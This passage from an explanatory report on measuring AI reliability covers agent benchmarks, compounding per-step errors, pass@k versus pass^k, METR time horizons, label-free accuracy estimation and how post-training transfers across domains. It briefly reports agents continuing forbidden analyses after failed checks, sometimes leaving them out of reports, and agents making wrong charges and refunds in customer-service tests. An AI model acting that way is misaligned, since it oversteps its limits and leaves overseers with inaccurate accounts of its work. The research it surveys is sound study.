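An average can also hide frequent errors in a minority of cases. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on industrial data analysis in which later stages depend on earlier checks. For example, if a gauge is unreliable, the agent should stop, because any further analysis of the gauge's readings is invalid. In matched comparisons, the models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Continuing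 is the right choice in 248 of the benchmark's 300 decisions, so an agent that always continued correctly and never stopped would get 83% of its decisions right while ignoring every failed check.

Running a forbidden analysis counted as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents and estimated that these agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where they should have stopped, with an interval from 31% to 61%.

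An average pass rate can also hide differences between users. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent with simulated customers of different personalities, and found pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task for different types of customer. They ran only 19 simulations, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but an airline could run the same comparison on its own customers.

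### Small errors over many steps

Agents often take many steps to complete a task, so an acceptable error rate for the whole task implies a much lower one for each step. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $s$, and any failed step ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability $s^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
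| 97% | 73.7% | 21.8% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks. If its per-step accuracy falls to 97% in a new domain, it completes only 4.8% of them, although the drop might seem trivial to someone who tested single steps. The average number of failed steps per task rises from one to three, and the chance of having none falls from roughly $e^{-1}$ to roughly $e^{-3}$.

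To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, the agent needs a per-step success rate of $s = 0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.9989$, or about one failure in 950 steps.

The formula underestimates the success rate if the agent can repair its own mistakes. An agent that gets 97% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors leaves only 0.3% of steps wrong, so it completes 74% of 100-step tasks. Recovery can therefore matter more than a small reduction in the basic error rate.

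An agent can notice a problem and still fail to recover from it. In 174 of the errors that Peng and colleagues recorded, the agent correctly reported the result of a check, then ran an analysis that the result ruled out. Telling agents explicitly that they were allowed to stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 models still chose correctly in less than half of the cases where they should not have continued.

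### One success or success every time

The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice an agent may fail at random, or it may always fail on the same tasks, and a single average doesn't distinguish the two. Two measures based on repeated runs do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task that the agent completes with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

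$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

and the score for a set of tasks is the average over the set. Here are two agents with the same average success rate and very different behaviour.

| | Solves every task 80% of the time | Always solves four fifths of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| Pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% |

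The first agent is useful where a checker can pick out a good result from several attempts. It would be a poor choice for an airline that needs the same refund request to get the same answer every time. The second agent suits unattended work if someone can find out which tasks it fails and keep those away from it. In an unfamiliar domain, identifying those tasks requires trials in that domain.

Raising an agent's observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, squaring 80% gives 64% for pass^2. Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate of 60%, since six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes.

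Real agents fall between the two extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

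*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, reports a similar mixture for a newer model, GPT-5. METR runs AI agents on tasks after timing skilled people on most of them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Time horizons at different success rates

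METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The headline figure uses a 50% success rate because that is the easiest to estimate. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time has to know how much shorter the tasks must be.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially with length, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon at success rate $p$ is

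$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which makes the 80% horizon 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by another ten. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had then measured, each would take about two more years of progress.

The constant-hazard rule was close for the best model Ord examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. It was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, whereas the rule gives 93 minutes at 80%. A METR-style curve drawn through the two measured horizons gives a success rate of about 66% on 93-minute tasks, so someone who relied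 on the rule would get roughly one failure in three instead of one in five.

METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which used a larger set of tasks, showed an even wider gap: 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Both figures are provisional because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method the following month. METR added the last model on the chart, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026 and warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

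One possible reason for the gap is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$ and $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls over time if $k$ is lower. The estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes, closer to METR's 27 but still too long. Matching both METR's 50% and 80% horizons takes a $k$ of about 0.48. Ord had expected a more human-like $k$ for this model and was puzzled that the estimate was close to those of other agents. He suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

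A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk of failure stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its combined 50% horizon is then about 3 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, compared with the 58 minutes that the constant-hazard rule would give. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the longer tasks that the agent is still likely to complete are mostly easy ones.

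Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk stays constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task twice as long, so requiring four successes in a row should cut the 50% horizon by a factor of four. If the risk falls as the task goes on, the cut should be larger, because each new attempt repeats the riskier early stage. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes cut the horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which is evidence against a falling risk.

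Zhao's own tests suggested the same for the five strongest models on METR's original tasks. On the newer set, the result depended on the source of the human times, and it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. His method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, but he could verify neither. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, although Zhao says he checked the results himself. His case against inferring a falling risk from the curves is much stronger than his evidence that the risk rises.

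The wide gap for Opus 4.5 may also come partly from the tasks METR used. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for AI and found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small change in measured success can therefore move a horizon a long way within that range, which includes the 27-minute figure. They also predicted results on held-out tasks better when they gave every model's curve the same slope. With METR's type of curve, a shared slope makes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons the same for every model, so much of the apparent difference in that ratio between models may be noise.

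The choice of curve has little effect on how models rank, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs 99% reliability. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential curve with METR's method on a set of mathematical programming problems, and the two ranked models in nearly the same order. But the estimated 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 4 minutes under the constant-hazard rule, about 7 seconds under METR's own type of curve, and about 2.5 seconds under a Weibull curve through METR's two figures.

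None of these extrapolations is a sound basis for deployment. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, says that the data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, so a figure from its software tasks can't set the limit for a hospital or an airline.

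### Reliability across two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers used 26 of the airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench and excluded the other 24, in which earlier work had found errors.

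Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model judged whether they had broken rules and how serious the violations were.

From these runs the team calculated twelve measures in four groups:

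- Consistency covers whether repeated runs get the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and consume similar resources.
- Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after tool failures, format changes and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers calibration, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, and a combined score for both.
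- Safety covers how often the agent obeys the rules and how severe its violations are.

The measure of consistent outcomes averages $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs on each task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent solves it in four of five runs. The measure therefore separates consistency from accuracy.

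Overall reliability, which excluded the safety measures, improved only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeat runs of tasks they could solve. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to rewording still varied a lot between models, although the newest generally did modestly better. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but the tests covered only some of the changes a deployed agent would meet.

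Recent agents were noticeably better calibrated, so their stated confidence is a better guide to their average success rate than that of earlier agents. They also broke rules much less often on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for sorting good results from bad ones. Agents generally became better at this sorting on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

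The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and its customer service sample was small, at 26 tasks. The team used one set of supporting software per benchmark, so other setups could give different results. The safety figures depend on a language model's judgement, and other researchers might choose different measures or weights. The team set the models' sampling randomness to zero where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Some of the apparent lack of progress in consistency could come from comparing older models at zero randomness with newer ones at a higher level.

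Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that a capable enough agent needs no separate measure of reliability. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports complete confidence. They accept this at 100% accuracy but argue that agents are far from that level on realistic tasks and that people keep designing harder benchmarks.

The range of possible pass^k values shows how far the objection holds. If runs are independent and the average success rate is $a$, pass^k must lie between $a^k$ and $a$. For eight runs, an average of 80% allows anything from 17% to 80%, an average of 99% allows 92.3% to 99%, and an average of 99.9% allows 99.2% to 99.9%. The range narrows as accuracy approaches 100%, leaving less room for inconsistency.

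However, accuracy does not measure how severe the remaining errors are. If the airline's agent handled 99.9% of requests correctly but one in ten of its mistakes exposed another customer's records, it would cause ten disclosures per 100,000 requests, ten times the airline's limit.

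## Choosing a system and predicting how well it will transfer

Once an organisation has set its limits, it has to pick a system, often with few or no labelled cases of its own. Suppose a hospital is choosing among several models that read chest X-rays. It needs only a ranking to pick the best one, but it must estimate that model's error rate to know whether the rate is acceptable. Evidence that ranks models well can still give a poor estimate of their error rates.

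### Accuracy in the old domain

Each model's score on data like its training data is the easiest evidence to get. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this score was a much better guide to accuracy in a new domain than theoretical bounds suggested. They plotted many image models' accuracy in an old domain against their accuracy in a new one. On most of their datasets, the points lay close to a rising line, whatever the models' design or length of training. Accuracy usually fell in the new domain, but the models that did best in the old domain also tended to do best in the new one.

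The line is straight once both accuracies have gone through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in the old domain gets about 78% in the new one, and a model with 95% gets about 87%, so a five-point lead grows to nine points. Estimating $a$ and $b$ directly requires labelled cases from the new domain, but ranking the models doesn't, as long as the line slopes upward.

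More recently, *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 models' scores on the NIH chest X-rays with their scores on four outside collections. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.86 and 0.89 for three of the collections but only 0.29 for the fourth. The fourth collection tests only for pneumonia, whereas the NIH score averages over 14 conditions. A hospital that wants a pneumonia detector should therefore compare the models' pneumonia scores.

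The 44 models ranged from fully trained networks to general image models with only a small classifier trained on top. A high correlation across such a range shows that old scores separate good models from bad ones, but it is much less useful for deciding which of three strong candidates to buy. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a single network with nearly equal old scores can have quite different new ones.

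The line can also slope downward, meaning that systems with higher scores on familiar data have lower scores on unfamiliar data. Zech and colleagues ran an experiment with artificially unequal pneumonia rates, in which a shortcut raised some networks' scores at the training hospitals. The five networks' ranking at Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at the training hospitals. Each network had its own training and test sets and the Indiana figures were rough, so this only illustrates how a reversal can arise.

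Harmful shortcuts may not be rare in practice, even though large benchmarks rarely showed such reversals overall. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of new-domain cases on which models with higher old-domain accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the new-domain cases.

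An average can hide this. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 new patients resemble the old ones and the other 2,000 lack a feature the system used as a shortcut.

| | Old domain | 8,000 similar patients | 2,000 without the shortcut | All new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Model B | 92% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A both in the old domain and on new patients overall, so a plot of new accuracy against old slopes upward. But the ranking reverses for the 2,000 patients without the shortcut, where B is wrong 60% of the time and A 40%. Searching thousands of cases for such a reversal will turn up some by chance, so the finding is most convincing when the selected cases share a recognisable feature, as Salaudeen and colleagues report theirs do.

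A good fit to a line can also result from which models happen to be plotted. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained classifiers to predict from census records whether an American earned more than $50,000, then tested them in other states. In one version, a language model first turned each record into a list of numbers. Many classifiers trained on these numbers collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all classifiers that collapse to the same answer land on the same point. A clump of such points some distance from the rest can produce a strong correlation whether or not the working models' accuracies are correlated. Anyone relying on a published correlation should therefore look at the plot.

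### Success on another unfamiliar test

A vendor may offer evidence that looks more relevant, such as a good result on a test from a domain absent from the model's training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such test predicts success on another. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few dozen examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

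Models that do well in the old domain tend to do well on every test, so two tests could be correlated for that reason alone. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model at many points during its tuning. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on test $d$ from the score in the old domain, and took the difference between the actual and the predicted score at each point $t$:

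$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{old}})$$

If a model is expected to score 70% on a test at one point in its tuning but scores 74%, its difference is +4 points. The partial correlation of two tests is the ordinary correlation between their differences. When it is positive, a model that does better than expected on one test tends to do better than expected on the other.

The partial correlation between the same two tests could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations. After tuning on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 76.8% on the SciTail test and 49.7% on the PAWS test, where guessing gets 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 60.7% on SciTail and 69.6% on PAWS, so someone who had only the SciTail results would have chosen the wrong model for PAWS.

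These partial correlations compare stages in the tuning of one model, whereas a buyer compares finished products. A buyer also doesn't care whether a model succeeds because of its general quality or something more specific, and the largest models did beat the smaller ones on most tests. An outside test may therefore still be useful for weeding out weak models, but the study gives little support for treating one good outside result as proof of a general ability to cope with new domains. The evidence covers a single language task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the team could not rule out that some of the tests were in the models' training data.

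Several outside tests are better than one, and a test is probably more useful if it differs from the old domain in the ways the buyer expects the new domain to differ than if it is merely unfamiliar. For instance, a hospital with older scanners would want results from other hospitals with older scanners.

### Estimates without labels

A hospital can run candidate models on its own X-rays even if it has no correct answers to check the outputs against. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate accuracy from the outputs alone, and most use the models' confidence or the agreement between models.

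Suppose a model was right on 88% of labelled cases from the old domain, with an average confidence of 92%. On the hospital's own images, its average confidence is 84%. The simplest method uses 84% as the accuracy estimate, which ignores the model's four-point overconfidence in the old domain. Another method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does. Confidence fell by eight points, so the estimate is 88 − 8 = 80%.

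A third method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The model got 12% of old cases wrong, so the cut-off is the confidence level that 12% of old cases fall below, say 0.70. If 23% of the hospital's images fall below 0.70, the estimated error is 23% and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

Agreement can replace confidence. One trains several copies of a model with different random seeds and counts how often two of them disagree. To see why this might equal the error rate, take an image for which a share $q_k$ of the copies choose answer $k$. Two random copies disagree with probability

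$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

If the copies' votes are well calibrated, so that an answer $k$ with a share $q_k$ of the votes is right with probability $q_k$, then the probability that a random copy is wrong exactly equals the probability that two random copies disagree. Two copies that disagree on 15% of the images would then each be wrong on about 15%. But if every copy relies on the same shortcut, they give the same wrong answers and the estimated error is too low.

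A related method uses the line between old and new accuracy but needs no labels from the new domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that where accuracy follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same one. The line can therefore be estimated from agreement, which can be measured without labels. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 93% of old images and 84% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 88% and 75%. On the stretched scale, these points give a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5. For a model with 90% accuracy on the old images, that line predicts 78% in the new domain.

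*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 18 image test settings. Simple average confidence missed the true error rate by 12.3 percentage points on average, disagreement between models by 14.9 and thresholded confidence by about 8.5. The paper's own method missed by 6.5 points. It combines the original model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, according to their confidence. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average miss only to 8.1 points, so CLIP accounted for a modest part of the method's accuracy.

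A miss of six or seven points is too large for many decisions. If a hospital can accept errors in 5% of cases, an estimate of 4% that could be off by that much doesn't show whether the system is accurate enough. The averages also hide wide variation. Thresholded confidence was within 2.5 points on photographs gathered to resemble ImageNet but missed by more than 19 points on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures.

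Ranking models is a less demanding use of the same methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 1,444 models and 29 new-domain datasets. It called a method effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the method's scores and the models' true accuracy was above 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | What differs from training | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
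|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals that supplied tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked well on artificial damage, which is what earlier studies had mostly tested. The methods did much worse on several natural shifts, including both medical datasets in the table. A hospital that ranked models by agreement on the Camelyon17 tissue images would have tended to favour the worse ones.

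Yu and colleagues attribute some of the worst results to models confidently using shortcuts. In a set of celebrity portraits, the training images linked blond hair with women, and models then confidently labelled blond men as not blond. The methods worked again when the team split another dataset by type of object, which created groups without a misleading correlation. All the women in the X-ray group are ill, so a method based on confidence would rate a model that confidently calls most people healthy as reliable, even though the model would be wrong about most of these women.

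Mahbub and Biswas tried to rank models with no data from the new domain at all. Their method, STAMP, takes pairs of X-rays of the same patient at different times, and pairs of X-rays of different patients. It measures how much a model's output differs within each kind of pair. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference, same patient}}{\text{average squared difference, different patients}}$$

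A score near 1 means that the output varies much more between patients than between images of the same patient, which suggests that the model responds more to the patient's condition than to how a technician took the picture. The ratio is more informative than stability alone, because a model that gave every patient the same output would be perfectly stable but useless. On one collection, stability alone had a slightly negative correlation with performance.

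STAMP ranked the 44 chest X-ray models well on three of the four outside collections, with correlations of about 0.85, and did far better than two methods that used images from the new domain. But the plain NIH score did slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.727 against 0.715 for STAMP. STAMP was more informative on everyday photographs, where it still predicted which models would do well after the team accounted for their ImageNet accuracy. A hospital that already has trustworthy old-domain scores therefore gains little by replacing them with STAMP, though STAMP may help to separate models whose scores are close.

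All these methods depend on assumptions about the shift, and no method can work for every shift. The discussion of Ben-David and colleagues' bound gave the extreme case of an email user who wants exactly what others call spam. A method that uses only the messages and the filter's outputs must return the same estimate for her as for everyone else, so the estimate is off by at least 50 points for her or for them. Hospitals disagree much less, but any difference in how they define pneumonia has the same effect on a smaller scale. STAMP's theory explicitly assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same.

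In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived guaranteed minimum accuracies for tuned language models. These minimums were only 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracies. The guarantees apply to new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and extending them to a different domain requires labelled cases from that domain.

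A small number of labels can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy about as well as the best methods that use none. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on $n$ randomly chosen labelled cases is off by about $0.8\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$ on average, or 6.5 percentage points when $n$ is 24. Two dozen labelled X-rays would therefore give an estimate about as accurate as Li and colleagues' method gave on average, without any assumption about the kind of shift, and the same labels can be used to test every candidate model. Methods that need no labels are still useful where labels are very slow or expensive to get, or for spotting a domain in which a model's confidence has clearly collapsed.

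### The breadth of training

A buyer can also look at a model's training data. Robotics offers unusually direct evidence of how that data affects transfer, because researchers can count the places where they collected it and then test the robot somewhere new.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied imitation learning, in which robots learn by copying demonstrations of a task. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. Performance in new places followed roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once each environment had a moderate number of demonstrations, adding more made little difference. Using this result, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to reach success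 rates of about 90% on two tasks, in new environments and with new objects.

If the failure rate follows a power law in the number of environments, high reliability can require a very large number of them. Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, and is 10% with 32 environments. Reaching 5% then takes 128 environments, and reaching 1% takes 3,200. The exponent is invented, and real tasks will have different ones, but under any power law each further halving of the failure rate multiplies the number of environments needed by a constant factor.

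Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics company, reported a similar pattern for harder chores in *π0.5*. Its robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from its training data. The company trained versions of the model on data from increasing numbers of locations, up to 104, and versions trained on more locations generally did better in unfamiliar rooms. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test locations. That comparison is more informative than a success rate alone because it suggests that the remaining failures came mainly from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliarity of the rooms.

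The mobile robots provided only about 400 hours of household recordings, and most of the training examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. Performance was clearly worse without the data from other robots. Data from a hundred homes might therefore not be enough for a system without this wider training.

Both studies count varied places within one kind of setting, and a robot trained in a hundred homes may still fail in a factory. Adding a second site can also backfire if the two have very different disease rates, as with the chest X-ray networks, because a network can then predict disease by recognising the site. Recognising the site probably helps less when there are many sites with varied rates. A million images from two hospitals could therefore prepare a network less well than far fewer images from fifty, so a hospital should ask a vendor how many hospitals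 supplied the training data and how they differed.

### The kind of post-training

After their broad initial training, language models go through post-training, which shapes them for particular uses. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning. A developer might, for example, reward a model for correct answers to mathematical problems. Recent studies have found that such training can improve a model's performance on tasks in other fields, leave it unchanged or make it worse, which matters to a buyer who works in one of those fields.

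In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training transferred widely between domains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 mathematical problems, using a program to check the final answers. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. When they trained the same base model on ordinary conversation, with rewards from a second model that predicts human preferences, its score on a mathematics test also rose, from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as after training on mathematics (79.8%).

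Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found almost no transfer beyond mathematics. They trained earlier Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematical problems. The models improved on other mathematical tests, both easy and hard, but gained only marginally on HumanEval and on science questions, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

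In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent in one simulated environment made it worse in others in 16 of 18 comparisons. They trained agents based on Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: an online shop (WebShop), household chores described in text (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Training on household chores raised one agent's success rate at them by 47 percentage points but lowered its success rate in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

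| | Starting models | Training | Effect outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, with checks on others | 5,000 prompts in mathematics, general knowledge or conversation | Large gains in programming and mathematics |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Over 50,000 mathematical problems | Marginal gains in programming and science, losses in logic for larger models |
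| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One simulated environment at a time | Losses in 16 of 18 comparisons |

Differences in the tasks explain some of the disagreement. Mathematical and programming problems both require a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. An agent in an online shop reads long product pages and chooses links, while an agent in a simulated kitchen issues short commands such as opening a fridge, so habits that help in one may be wrong in the other. Liu and colleagues' agents also had fragile starting skills. The basic model almost always failed in the shop, so the team first gave it a short course of reinforcement learning there. Later training elsewhere wiped out much of what it had learned there.

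Neither the tasks nor the type of reward explains the difference between Yin's and Tan's results, because both teams trained on mathematics, used automatic checks of the final answer and tested on HumanEval. When Yin and colleagues kept the problems the same but replaced the checker with the preference model, most mathematics scores changed little and the programming scores fell by a few points. The reward mattered much more for conversation. Training on conversation with the preference model raised the score on one test of chat quality from 4.3% to 61.2%, while training on mathematics with the checker raised it to 29.9%.

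The starting model is a more likely explanation. A base model has had little or no training in answering requests, so almost any reinforcement learning may teach it to use abilities it already has. Yin and colleagues checked for this in mathematics and found that the gains came mostly from fewer reasoning errors and very little from fewer badly formatted answers. They did not report the same analysis for programming, where the gain was three times as large. The two teams also used different training algorithms, problems and test procedures, and neither isolated the effects of these differences. Even among the favourable results, the Qwen3 model's score on a set of hard science questions stayed at 43.4% after training on mathematics with the checker.

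Liu and colleagues found that agents trained on Sokoban or in the laboratory kept more of their other skills than agents trained in the shop or on household chores. Sokoban and the laboratory both required long plans and gave the agent a fair amount of information to read at each step. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than training on lifelike household chores. The team acknowledges that four environments are too few to establish the cause, so it also ran an experiment. Adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agents read during training raised their average success in other environments by between 6% and 43% in relative terms. The agent trained on household chores then succeeded in the shop 23.8% of the time instead of 15.2%, still well below its 34.4% before training.

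Showing the model examples from several environments before reinforcement learning also helped, but only for the environments included. With this preparation, training on Sokoban lowered success in the shop by 11% of its starting level instead of 56%. The examples did not include Sokoban, and training in the shop cut the prepared agent's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the unprepared agent's score stayed about level (12.5% before and 12.8% after). A buyer whose work resembles none of a vendor's training environments could therefore be worse off with the more heavily prepared model. Having the agents reason step by step during training helped preserve their skills in other environments, though it did not always improve their scores in the training environment.

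These experiments used fairly small open models, mostly trained on one narrow source at a time. Developers of commercial models often combine several kinds of reward and many kinds of task, which should reduce the harm, but they seldom publish enough detail for a buyer to check. So a vendor's announcement that a new version is much better at mathematics or coding is weak evidence of how well it will handle insurance claims or hospital letters, and it could be worse at them than the old version. The buyer can find out before switching by giving both versions the same few dozen tasks from her own work.

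## Allowing repeated attempts with a check on the result

A system that usually fails in a new domain can still be useful if it can try again and someone can tell when it has succeeded. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a hard bug in an unfamiliar codebase, and each attempt has a 10% chance of working. She runs the agent up to 20 times from the same starting point and keeps the first fix that works. The agent learns nothing between attempts, so its chance of success stays the same each time, but she is far more likely to get a working fix than she would be with a single attempt.

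### The retry formula

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a result, such as a test suite, a proof verifier, a person or another model. Suppose the programmer's checker never makes a mistake, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Her chance of a working fix within $k$ attempts is pass@k, or $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ = 10% and $k$ = 20, this is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

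If $p$ falls to 2% in a new domain, 20 attempts succeed only 33% of the time, and getting back to 88% takes about 105 attempts. One success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. If an attempt and its check cost $2 together, a working fix costs an average of $20 when $p$ is 10% and $100 when $p$ is 2%. A drop in performance that would ruin a product limited to one attempt per task may therefore only raise the cost of a product that allows repeated attempts.

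### Checkers that accept wrong answers

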